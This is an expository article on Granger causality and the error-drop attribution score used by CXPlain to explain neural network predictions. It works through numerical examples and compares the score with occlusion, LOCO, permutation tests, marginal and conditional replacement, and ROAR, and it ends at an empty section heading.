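# Granger causality as a basis for explaining neural network predictions

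## Background: Granger causality, structural causal models and attribution

Granger causality defines cause in terms of prediction. One variable Granger-causes another if knowing the first makes the second easier to predict. The econometrician Clive Granger proposed this definition in 1969 for time series, which are records of a quantity at regular intervals, such as monthly prices. About fifty years later, machine-learning researchers adapted it to explain the outputs of neural networks. Their methods remove an input from a network, measure how much worse its predictions become, and treat the difference as that input's causal contribution. Whether this contribution should be called causal depends on what Granger's definition requires and how it differs from the other main account of causation in statistics, which concerns what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable.

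### Explaining a single prediction

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples with known answers. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why a network assigned a 90% probability of pneumonia to one patient's chest X-ray. A doctor may want to know which region of the image led to that figure, while an engineer may care more about which internal part of the network was responsible for it. The usual answer to either question is an attribution, which gives each input or part of the network a number measuring how much it mattered to the prediction. The network under study is called the target model.

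Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. For numerical forecasts, a common choice is the squared error, so a forecast of 3 when the true value is 5 has a loss of 4. For a choice among categories, the standard loss is cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

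Most attribution methods measure changes in the model's output rather than its loss. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if each input changed slightly. LIME makes many random variations of one example, runs the target model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change in output when an input is added to each possible combination of the other inputs. None of the three normally requires the correct answer. The error-drop score, which is the model's loss without an input minus its loss with it, does require it, and this is the score whose defenders appeal to Granger.

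### Granger's definition

Economists in the 1960s often had two time series that moved together but no experiment to show which one drove the other, or whether each drove the other, which Granger called feedback. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta's (2013) British Academy memoir, *Clive Granger*, earlier econometric work had treated causation as a relation between variables at the same moment. Granger instead made the direction of time central. He took the idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1956 had called one signal causal to another if the first signal's past helps to predict the second.

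The definition appears in Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*. Let X be the suspected cause and Y the effect (the original has the letters the other way round). Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous period, and U − X the same information with the series X struck out. Write σ²(Y | U) for the variance of the error that the best possible forecast of Y from U would make. Then X causes Y if

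σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

Each side of the inequality has its own best predictor. Leaving out X means building a new predictor from the remaining information, rather than replacing X with a blank in the original predictor's input.

Nobody has all the information in the universe, and Granger called this the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definition. To get something that economists could test, he replaced U with a chosen set D of relevant series and the best possible predictor with the best linear one. The result, in his own careful phrase, was "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". The usual test is a regression, which MathWorld's *Granger Causality* writes out for p past values of each series:

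Yₜ = c + α₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + αₚYₜ₋ₚ + β₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + βₚXₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here εₜ is the part of Y that past values do not explain. If every β is zero, the past of X does not improve the prediction of Y from its own past, so X does not Granger-cause Y.

Take a shop that hands out leaflets. Let Y be its daily sales and X the number of leaflets, both as deviations from their averages in some convenient unit, and suppose that the truth is

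Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + 2Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

The owner picks the number of leaflets at random each day, with variance 1, and the everyday luck e has variance 4. A forecaster who knows only past sales can predict the 0.5Yₜ₋₁ part but not the rest, so the error variance is 2² × 1 + 4 = 8. A forecaster who also knows yesterday's leaflets misses only the luck, so the error variance falls to 4. Leaflets therefore Granger-cause sales, but sales do not Granger-cause leaflets, because past sales don't help predict the number of leaflets.

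With real data, the comparison should use observations that were not used to fit the forecasts, because adding a variable to a regression almost always lowers the error on the data used for fitting, even if the variable is irrelevant. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) used out-of-sample forecasts to study whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse. Most later users tested within the sample, and Hendry and Teräsvirta report that this disappointed Granger.

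In *Testing for Causality* (1980, reprinted in 2001), Granger gave a more general definition and then narrowed it again for practical use. Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, sets out its parts. In the general version X causes Y if striking X from the available information changes the probability of any outcome for the next value of Y. That covers cases in which X affects only how widely Y varies and leaves its average alone. Three axioms stand behind it:

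- The past and present may cause the future, and the future cannot cause the past.
- The information set contains nothing redundant, so a variable that is an exact function of others stays out of it.
- Causal relationships keep the same direction over time.

Granger also defined a weaker notion for practical use, the "prima facie" cause, where the information set contains only the histories of X and Y.

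Applications of Granger causality rely mainly on two assumptions. One is the first axiom, that the cause comes before the effect. The other is completeness, that the forecaster has all the relevant information. Completeness is not listed as an axiom because it is part of the definition, which takes the information set to be everything there is to know. When an economist uses a handful of series instead, completeness becomes an assumption about the world that is usually doubtful.

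Granger also wrote that the theory is "not relevant for nonstochastic variables", meaning those with no randomness. For example, if one series is always bt and another always c(t + 1), the past of either series predicts the first perfectly, so comparing prediction errors cannot show whether the second causes the first.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose that air pressure varies around its normal level and that low pressure today brings strong wind tomorrow. A barometer records the pressure with some error. Let Z be the pressure, X the barometer reading and Y the wind, again as deviations from their averages:

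Xₜ = Zₜ + uₜ

Yₜ = −2Zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

To keep the arithmetic short, let each day's pressure be independent of the day before, with variance 1, and let all the variables have normal distributions. The instrument error u has variance 0.25 and the remaining luck e has variance 1. The best forecasts of tomorrow's wind then have these error variances:

| Information available | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Past wind | 5.0 |
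| Past wind and barometer | 1.8 |
| Past wind and pressure | 1.0 |
| Past wind, pressure and barometer | 1.0 |

An analyst who has only the wind and barometer records sees the variance fall from 5.0 to 1.8 and concludes that the barometer Granger-causes the wind. Both assumptions seem to hold, because the barometer reading comes first and the analyst has used every available series. But if the information set includes the pressure itself, the barometer adds nothing to the prediction and the apparent cause disappears. Granger warned in 1969 of such "spurious causality" when a third series drives the two under study.

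His own example has the same structure, with one more instrument. Two noisy series both record a hidden one, which drives the series to be forecast. Granger wrote that neither instrument causes the outcome when both are in the set, although their sum would. That isn't quite right by his own definition. With a second barometer of the same quality and independent errors, the error variance is about 1.44 with both instruments and 1.8 with either one alone, so each still counts as a cause. His claim does hold for two perfect barometers, because the forecast is just as good without either one and gets much worse only when both are removed. The 1980 axiom against redundant information excludes that case. In 1969 Granger proposed widening the set to include the hidden series, which works if someone has measured it.

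### Why economists say "predictive causality"

In 1972 the economist Christopher Sims showed that the money supply Granger-causes national income in the United States, which seemed to support the monetarist view that changes in money are the main cause of business cycles. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* recounts that, in the debate that followed, economists came to agree that the concept concerns "predictability and not control". Sims's finding did not imply that the Federal Reserve could steer the economy by changing the money supply. Granger had simply used the word "causality", but others added his name to distinguish this predictive sense from causality in the sense of control. The term "predictive causality" serves the same purpose.

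A Granger test can point to the wrong cause or miss a real one. Suppose that firms foresee inflation correctly and stock up before prices rise. Their purchases come first and predict the inflation, so the test points from purchases to inflation although, as Maziarz explains, the expected price rise prompted the purchases. Coming first is therefore weaker evidence of causation than it seems when people can look ahead. Buiter's *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* defends a proof that an effective policy instrument can fail to Granger-cause its target. For example, if a central bank sets its interest rate by a fixed rule based only on past inflation, past rates can be worked out from past inflation and cannot improve a forecast that already uses it, even though the rate may strongly affect inflation.

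Measuring too rarely can also make a one-way influence look mutual, as in work on money and income that Maziarz cites. No study includes every variable, and Hendry and Teräsvirta note that adding more can reverse a finding that X does or does not Granger-cause Y.

Leamer (1985) considered whether economists could draw causal conclusions from regressions of this kind without prior theory, and answered "quite clearly no". The one exception he allowed was that someone who has directly tested a change to the system can plan further changes from the observed correlations without theory.

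### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model supplies the mathematics for such changes. It is a set of equations, one for each variable that has causes in the model, and each equation gives the way in which nature produces that variable from its causes. The equals sign therefore has a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

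Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone then forces the flame to low by other means, we represent this by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on the flame changes its effects and not its causes.

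Replacing one equation in this way is called an intervention, and do(X = a) denotes setting X to the value a. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the framework, writes P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y = y if someone set X to x across the whole population. A randomised trial estimates this probability because chance decides who gets the treatment, so people's usual reasons for taking it have no effect. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x) describes only the cases in which X happened to be x.

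For the barometer, observing a reading and setting it lead to different predictions. If the reading is −1, the pressure is probably low, by 0.8 on average after allowing for instrument error, and the expected wind is 1.6 above normal. If somebody pushes the needle to −1 with a finger, the equation for X becomes X = −1, but the equation for Y doesn't contain X and so stays the same. The expected wind is then exactly normal. More data on readings and wind would not remove this difference.

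In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal if it cannot. Correlation and regression are associational, while intervention and confounding are causal. Every causal conclusion therefore needs at least one causal assumption that observational data cannot test. For example, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show that curing a symptom would leave the disease in place. Granger's inequality is associational by this criterion because it compares two forecast errors, both of which are determined by a joint distribution. It provides evidence about interventions only under a further assumption, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

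A neural network complicates this picture by adding a second system. With enough data, a network trained to forecast wind from the barometer will come close to the best forecast, −1.6 times the reading. That rule is itself a structural equation, and it is unusually convenient to study because anybody with access to the network can set the input and observe the output. Moving the needle to −1 raises the forecast to 1.6 but does not change the wind, so the barometer reading is a cause of the forecast but not of the wind. The loss depends on both systems because it compares the forecast with the wind.

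## The error-drop score: from prediction error to causal contribution

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, tied the error-drop score to Granger's definition and called the link "previously unreported". They built the score into the training of one kind of network. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, then adapted it to any target model, including one that someone else has trained.

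### Calculating the score

Let f be the target model, X the inputs of one example, xᵢ one of those inputs, y the correct answer and L the loss. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on all the inputs and compute its loss, ε(X) = L(y, f(X)).
2. Remove xᵢ, run the model again and compute the new loss, ε(X∖i) = L(y, f(X∖i)).
3. Subtract the first loss from the second: Δεᵢ = ε(X∖i) − ε(X).
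4. Divide by the sum of the drops for all inputs to get a share: ωᵢ = Δεᵢ / ΣⱼΔεⱼ.

Removing an input usually means replacing its value with zero or with its average over the dataset. With p inputs, the model must run p + 1 times per example. For photographs, Schwab and Karlen treated each 16 × 16 pixel block as one input, because removing a single pixel rarely changes a model's output much. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph then has 196 inputs and needs 197 runs.

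Suppose that a classifier has three inputs and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The loss is cross-entropy.

| Inputs | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Error drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | 0.1054 | | |
| Without input 1 | 0.60 | 0.5108 | 0.405 | 0.775 |
| Without input 2 | 0.80 | 0.2231 | 0.118 | 0.225 |
| Without input 3 | 0.90 | 0.1054 | 0 | 0 |

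Input 1 gets about three-quarters of the credit, input 2 gets the rest and input 3 gets none.

The shares depend partly on the loss. With cross-entropy, each drop is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, here ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.405 for input 1. A fall from 0.09 to 0.06 would give the same drop, but few people would call it equally important. If the loss were the squared distance from certainty, (1 − p)² for a probability p, the drops would be 0.15 and 0.03 and the shares 0.833 and 0.167. According to the CXPlain software's documentation, users choose both the loss and the method of removal, so two people can get different shares for the same prediction.

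Dividing by the total also hides how large the drops were. Drops of 4 and 1 produce shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do drops of 0.004 and 0.001, even though removing either input in the second case barely changes the error.

### When removing an input helps

Now suppose that removing input 3 raises the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.95. Input 3 was making the prediction worse, and its error drop is 0.051 − 0.105 = −0.054. The sum of the drops falls from 0.523 to 0.469, and the three shares become 0.864, 0.251 and −0.115. They still add to 1, but they are no longer a probability distribution, because a probability cannot be negative. The shares of inputs 1 and 2 also rise, although removing either of them has the same effect as before.

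When the model is wrong, dividing each error drop by the sum of the drops can reverse the signs. Suppose a model with two inputs gives the correct class a probability of only 0.3. Without input 1 the probability falls to 0.2, and without input 2 it rises to 0.6. The drops are 0.405 and −0.693, so their sum is negative. Input 1, which helped the prediction, therefore gets a share of −1.41, while input 2, which hurt it, gets 2.41. If removing any single input leaves the loss unchanged, as can happen when inputs duplicate one another, the formula divides zero by zero.

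Schwab and Karlen state that the shares lie between 0 and 1, which is true only if no two drops have opposite signs and at least one drop is not zero. They don't say what to do otherwise. This matters because their method trains a second network to reproduce the shares. That network's last layer can output only positive numbers that add up to 1, and the training objective, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes the logarithm of each target share, which is not a real number for a negative share such as −0.115.

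It seems better to report the drops themselves, with their signs, than to remove the negative values before dividing. Setting negative drops to zero restores the scores of 0.775, 0.225 and 0 in the three-input example, but makes a harmful input look irrelevant. Taking absolute values gives 0.702, 0.204 and 0.094, which is arguably worse because the harmful input then appears to have helped. Readers can understand negative scores, which other importance measures already report. The textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* notes that importance may be negative when a model performs better without a feature.

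### Granger's two assumptions

Schwab and Karlen justify the word "causal" by arguing that a trained model meets Granger's assumptions that the cause comes before the effect and that the forecaster has all the relevant variables. Observational data generally cannot verify these assumptions. But a model's inputs "mathematically always precede its output", because the computer needs them to calculate it. On deterministic hardware and software, only the inputs influence the output, so no hidden common cause can explain the link between them, as air pressure explained the link between the barometer and the wind.

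The inputs are complete and come before the model's output, as the argument assumes. But the score measures the model's error in predicting the label, and either assumption can fail for the label. If a network predicts wind from a barometer reading alone, its inputs leave out the pressure that drives the wind. A chest X-ray is taken after the pneumonia it reveals has begun, so the input doesn't come before the label.

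Schwab and Karlen's definition contains the same slip. They define an input as causing the output if we can predict *the output* better with the input than without it. Taken literally, this would make the error with all inputs always zero, because running the model reproduces its output exactly. Their formula instead compares the output with the label.

CXPlain departs from Granger in two further ways. It keeps one model and blanks out an input, whereas his definition calls for a new predictor. The second, important difference is that its score concerns a single example, whereas his quantities are variances, which average over many forecasts.

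### Helping the model and influencing it

The barometer network multiplies the reading by −1.6, so it forecasts a wind of 1.6 when the reading is −1. If we replace the reading with its average, zero, the forecast is 0. The reading has therefore moved the forecast by 1.6, regardless of what the wind turns out to be.

The error drop depends on the actual wind, even when the input, the network and the forecast stay the same. If the wind turns out to be 2, the squared error is 0.16 with the reading and 4 without it, a drop of 3.84. If the wind is 0.5, the errors are 1.21 and 0.25, and the drop is −0.96. At a wind of exactly 0.8, the drop is zero. Given a reading of −1, the wind falls below 0.8 about 28% of the time, which makes the error drop negative even though the network is making the best forecast that the barometer allows.

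Averaging over many days removes the effect of luck and gives a mean drop of 5.0 − 1.8 = 3.2. This equals the reduction in variance that Granger's comparison gives for the barometer because, with a single input and a linear rule, replacing the reading with its average is as good as building a new forecast without it, which is not true in general. For a single prediction, though, the score depends on both the input's influence on the model and whether the model happened to be right.

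A classifier can show the opposite problem, where an input has a large influence but a score of zero. Suppose a photograph shows a cat. With all inputs, the model gives cat a probability of 0.1, dog 0.8 and fox 0.1. Without one patch of the image, it gives cat 0.1, dog 0.1 and fox 0.8. Removing the patch changes the model's answer from dog to fox, but the probability of cat stays at 0.1, so the loss stays at 2.30 and the patch scores zero. In the public NeurIPS reviews of *CXPlain* (2019), a reviewer raised this objection and pointed out that somebody debugging a classifier could well want to know about such pixels. The same reviewer imagined that people would mostly want explanations for outliers and failures. If so, the score is weakest in the cases where people most need it, because the shares can also change sign when the model fails.

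The obvious alternative is to ignore the label and compare the model's output without the input to its output with all inputs. For probabilities, we can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reduced output from the full one, which is never negative and is zero only if the two agree. The patch that turned a fox into a dog then scores 0.7 × ln 8 ≈ 1.46. For the barometer, the squared change in the forecast is 2.56 on every day with a reading of −1. This alternative would also fit Schwab and Karlen's verbal definition better, because it measures how well the remaining inputs predict the output.

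However, it measures something different. A hospital that wants to know which measurements make its model more accurate should use the label, because an input can strongly influence a model and make it worse. Some software, such as CatBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, offers both kinds of measure. Its documentation page, *Feature importance*, describes a score for the change in the loss that can be negative. Another CatBoost score measures how much the prediction changes on average when a feature's value changes, and needs no labels.

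### The score among other removal methods

Researchers had been removing inputs and watching what happened long before anyone cited Granger for it. Schwab and colleagues acknowledged that measuring how much a model's performance falls without a feature "is not new" and is common practice in ablation studies. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found 26 methods that work by removal, and showed that three choices determine each of them:

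- How does the method remove inputs? It may set them to zero, blur them, average over other values they could have taken, or train a new model without them.
- What does it measure? It may look at one prediction, the loss on one prediction, or the loss over a whole dataset.
- How does it summarise the results? It may remove each input once, or average over many combinations of inputs, as the Shapley value does.

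CXPlain removes each input once by setting it to zero and measures the loss on one prediction. Schwab and Karlen also allow replacing the input with its average value, and in an experiment with short text messages they deleted the word. The most similar method is occlusion, which covers part of an image and records the change in the prediction. Occlusion removes inputs in the same way and also removes each one once, so CXPlain differs from it only in using the loss.

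Three other methods remove each input once. Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, trains a new model without the input and compares the two models' losses over the dataset. A permutation test keeps the model and shuffles the input's values among the examples. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, defines importance as the resulting fall in the model's score. Prediction difference analysis, or PredDiff, averages the model's prediction for one example over the values that the missing input is likely to have, given the other inputs. It reports the change in the prediction and needs no label.

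All of these can be worked out for the barometer network, whose only input is the reading:

| Method | Removal | Quantity measured | Result for the barometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | New model without the reading | Loss over all days | 3.2 |
| Permutation test | Readings shuffled between days | Loss over all days | 6.4 |
| PredDiff | Average over likely readings | One forecast | 1.6 when the reading is −1 |
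| Occlusion | Reading set to zero | One forecast | 1.6 when the reading is −1 |
| CXPlain | Reading set to zero | Loss on one forecast | 3.84 if the wind is then 2, −0.96 if it is 0.5 |

The permutation test gives twice the LOCO figure because shuffling does more than remove information. It replaces the barometer reading with one from another day, which the network still weights as heavily as the correct one, and the mean squared error rises to 8.2. A forecaster with no barometer would have an error of only 5.0. So even in a linear problem with one input, there are at least two answers to how much worse the model is without that input.

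The methods also differ in which model they describe. *Introduction to Feature Importance*, from an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that people usually want a feature's importance within one fixed model, while LOCO compares that model with another. CXPlain stays with the fixed model, so it shares a limitation that the scikit-learn guide describes for permutation tests. A feature of low importance to a bad model may be very important to a good one.

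The three choices also help explain why the error-drop score takes less computation than the Shapley value. The score removes each input once instead of trying every combination, which for 20 inputs means 21 runs instead of more than a million. Schwab and colleagues attribute the reduction from factorial to linear computation in the number of features to a "subtle change in definition": their score measures a contribution to the reduction in error, whereas they describe the Shapley value as measuring a contribution to the output. But that change doesn't account for the saving. Occlusion measures the output and takes as little computation as CXPlain, while LossSHAP, another of the 26 methods, measures the loss and still averages over combinations.

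Another NeurIPS reviewer objected strongly to the summary that takes less computation. Masking inputs one by one amounts to assuming that their contributions simply add up, which the reviewer considered very unlikely for a deep network.

### In what sense the score is causal

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace removal back to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and an effect occurs in only one of them, then that circumstance is the cause or part of it. When people ask what would have happened if some factor had been absent, psychologists call this subtractive counterfactual reasoning. Running a network twice, with one input missing the second time, follows this pattern closely.

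On this view, CXPlain is causal only in the sense in which all 26 methods are. CXPlain and occlusion can run the same network on the same blanked-out images, and they differ only in that CXPlain then subtracts losses while occlusion subtracts predictions. If subtracting losses reveals a cause, then so does subtracting predictions. The link to Granger doesn't set CXPlain apart either, because LOCO fits Granger's definition better. LOCO builds a new predictor from the remaining information and compares errors over a whole dataset, as the definition requires. One NeurIPS reviewer compared the error drop to the partial F statistic, which measures how much a variable adds to a regression that already contains the others. The comparison is apt, but the partial F statistic, like LOCO, involves fitting a model a second time.

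I would qualify the verdict in one respect, if "I" belonged in a reference work: the 26 methods don't all change the same thing.

The verdict groups together methods that work differently. Setting an input to zero or shuffling it changes what a fixed network receives, while LOCO changes what the training procedure receives, so it measures how well a network could learn without that input. PredDiff replaces the input with values that the other inputs make likely, so its result depends on correlations in the data as well as on the network.

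CXPlain's score has a fairly simple causal interpretation if we set Granger causality aside. Masking a feature with zero is the intervention do(xᵢ = 0) on the network's input, and the error drop is the effect of that intervention on the loss for one example, with the correct answer held fixed. This needs no assumption about hidden causes, because the person running the network sets the input directly. Schwab and Karlen rejected this interpretation in their response to the reviewers, saying that they did not aim to estimate what would happen if a feature's value changed. This is odd, because masking changes a feature's value and the score measures the resulting change in loss.

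Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, proposes interpreting explainable AI in entirely non-causal terms. This has some merit if the model is just a function, since f(X) then follows from X mathematically, as 4 follows from 2 + 2, and is not caused by it. But a network running on a computer is also a physical process, and changing its input changes its output, which is enough for an intervention in Pearl's sense.

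The effect depends on the replacement value. For example, if the barometer reads −1 and the wind turns out to be 2, replacing the reading with 0 raises the squared error by 3.84, while replacing it with 1 raises it by 12.8. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why an average, or even worse a zero, should be a meaningful substitute for a missing value, and suggested using a distribution of values instead.

The effect is also limited to the network. Schwab and Karlen say that their scores "do not in any way indicate" a causal relationship between the corresponding variables in the real world. For example, the barometer has an average score of 3.2, but moving its needle does not change the wind. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* adds that different models fitted to the same data can give very different importances.

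## What removing one input at a time can and cannot show

Two networks can make identical forecasts on every day of a dataset and still get different error drops for the same input. Masking, as in CXPlain, measures how one fixed network responds when someone overwrites an input, whereas refitting, as in LOCO, measures what the remaining inputs can predict, which was Granger's question. The two methods agree for a single barometer reading but can differ when inputs carry overlapping information, with one input duplicating another as the extreme case.

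### Two copies of one reading

Suppose the wind forecaster receives the barometer reading twice, through two cables, as x₁ and x₂. The copies always match, so the three networks below make the same forecast, −1.6 times the reading, with the same mean squared error of 1.8. Masking a copy here means setting it to its average, which is zero.

| Network's forecast | Drop from masking x₁ | Drop from masking x₂ | Drop from refitting without one copy |
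|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6x₁ | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −3.2x₁ + 1.6x₂ | 12.8 | 3.2 | 0 |

Refitting without one copy gives zero for all three networks, because the new network can use the remaining copy. This correctly describes the data, since neither copy adds anything to the other, but it doesn't distinguish the three networks, which an engineer may need to do. Masking exactly predicts what happens if the first cable comes loose and sends a zero: the first network does no better than a forecaster with no barometer, while the second loses only a quarter of the barometer's benefit.

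Masking looks bad in the third network, where removing x₁ raises the error by 12.8, four times the barometer's total contribution to accuracy. Without x₁ the forecast becomes +1.6 times the reading, so the network predicts calm when a storm is coming. In the second network, masking one copy at a time understates the barometer's contribution. The separate increases in error add up to 1.6, but masking both copies together raises the error by 3.2.

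All of these figures come from days when the two copies disagree, which never happens in the training data. The data do not favour any of the three networks, so which one training produces may depend on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Refitting can also mislead, because it gives each input a score of zero, yet deleting both loses the whole benefit of the barometer. Neighbouring pixels, neighbouring time steps and the edges of a graph also overlap, though less completely.

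### What to put in an input's place

Most networks need a number for every input, so masking an input means replacing its value with another. Zero is the simplest choice. It is harmless for the barometer, where zero means average pressure, but no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. In a photograph, zero means black, so masking a region that is already black changes nothing, and the region scores zero however much the network relies on its darkness.

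Replacing an input with its average avoids absurd magnitudes, but the average may be a value that no example has, such as 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. An input that already equals its average also scores zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend this zero score when the question is why an output differs from the average output, since an average input can't explain the difference. The score is harder to defend if the question is whether the network uses the input at all.

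Blurring part of an image removes only some of the information, because colours and rough shapes remain. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that stand-ins that removed more information also pushed images further off-distribution. They tested 11 stand-ins on two image classifiers, ResNet50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the picture, and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set. They measured the information removed by the drop in the network's class scores, and the shift off-distribution by how far the image moved from its nearest neighbour in the data, as the network represents images internally. For most of the stand-ins, an image made of nothing else still led the network to name some class with confidence, so a patch that looks blank to a person can still influence the prediction.

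The choice of stand-in also affects which attribution method appears best. A common test replaces pixels in order of their attributed importance and records how quickly the output falls. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods in this test changed with the stand-in, and proved that this happens even for linear models. Occlusion is among the methods with the best possible score when the test replaces pixels with zeros, and the plain gradient is among those with the best possible score when the test adds random noise to the pixels.

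A more ambitious method uses a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible. Picard and colleagues explain why this can fail, using the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we mask the snow, the generative model fills the gap with snow again because the rest of the image suggests a snowy scene. The classifier's output barely changes, so the snow looks unimportant even though it is the one thing the classifier relies on.

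### Marginal or conditional draws

A method can average the network's output over many replacement values instead of using just one. Marginal replacement draws these values from the missing input's overall distribution and ignores the rest of the example. Conditional replacement, which PredDiff uses, draws them from the input's distribution given the other inputs. For the duplicated barometer, a marginal draw for x₁ is a reading from some other day, while a conditional draw always equals x₂.

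Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement. They separate the features of the real object from the numbers that somebody types into the algorithm. The real features may cause one another or share hidden causes. But the typed numbers cause the output and nothing else, and we can set any of them without disturbing the rest. If we fix a group T of inputs at the values x_T and leave the others to vary as they naturally do, the expected output is

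E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where X_rest follows its ordinary joint distribution, with no conditioning on x_T. This is marginal replacement. It requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world outside the computer.

One example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 0.5, and Shapley values divide that 0.5 between the inputs. Marginal replacement, which draws a removed input from its overall distribution, assigns all 0.5 to x₁. Conditional replacement, which draws it from its distribution given the remaining input, assigns 0.25 to each, because x₂ determines x₁.

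The theory behind SHAP was based on conditional replacement, but the software approximated it with marginal draws. Other researchers were working on closer approximations. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal draws were already the right choice and that these changes would make the method worse.

Their experiments are less persuasive than their argument. They used linear models and defined an input's true attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal draws gave smaller errors on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. But for a linear model, marginal Shapley values equal that attribution exactly, apart from sampling error, and someone who prefers conditional replacement would have defined the true attribution differently.

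One argument for conditional replacement is that marginal draws create impossible inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for risk management, where strongly correlated features can get implausibly large attributions. In the third barometer network, for example, averaging the forecasts over marginal draws for x₁ still gives a drop of 12.8.

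Covert and colleagues also argue that conditional replacement is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. For example, if a network outputs the correct probabilities, averaging its outputs over conditional draws of a missing input gives the correct probabilities given the remaining inputs. The best refitted model would output the same probabilities, so conditional replacement estimates Granger's comparison without training a second network. Like refitting, it gives zero for both copies of the barometer reading in all three networks.

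That agreement is also its weakness as an explanation of a network. Conditional replacement scores x₁ at zero in a network that uses only x₁. It never credits an unused input when we remove inputs one at a time, though it can when we use it to compute Shapley values. Conditional distributions are also hard to estimate, especially with many inputs.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right kind of draw depends on the application. The 2026 survey still divides them by application, with marginal replacement for debugging a model and conditional replacement for predictive importance. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third option that uses known causal relations among the features. If the error-drop score is to be called causal, the marginal draw seems fairly clearly the right choice, because it intervenes on the network, as CXPlain's zeros and averages do.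 A conditional draw measures information, which is what the appeal to Granger supports.

### How much of the damage is lost information?

Interventions on a network are easy to define, but we may learn little from the result about how the network treats ordinary inputs. For example, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs, and it classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, the trained network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

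Most of the useful information was therefore still present in a tenth of the pixels. Removing the rest lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points for a network trained on images with such gaps, and by 76 points for one trained on intact images. We can't attribute the whole difference to unfamiliar images, because the original network may have relied on pixels that a network trained without them does not need, as with the two cables. A masking test alone cannot separate these explanations.

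Hooker and colleagues turned the comparison into a test of attribution methods called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their attributed importance.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on each altered dataset.
4. Record how far test accuracy falls. A good ranking should make it fall steeply.

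They tried 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets. Three popular gradient-based methods appeared to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than ranking the pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates did far better than random.

A test on a small artificial dataset shows why retraining matters. Only 4 of its 16 features were useful, and the researchers ranked the features in reverse order of usefulness. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features, 75% of the total.

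ROAR has problems too, two of which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. It tests new networks instead of the one that people want explained, and accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing an attribution map in ways that cannot add information about the network often improves its ROAR score. Blurrier maps tended to do better. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe another problem, which is that the positions of the blanks can reveal the label. If a method always blanks the left side of cat images and the right side of dog images, a retrained network can distinguish them by the position of the blanks alone. A good ROAR score is thus weaker evidence than it first appeared to be, but the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% is unaffected because it doesn't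 depend on any attribution method.

### Missingness bias

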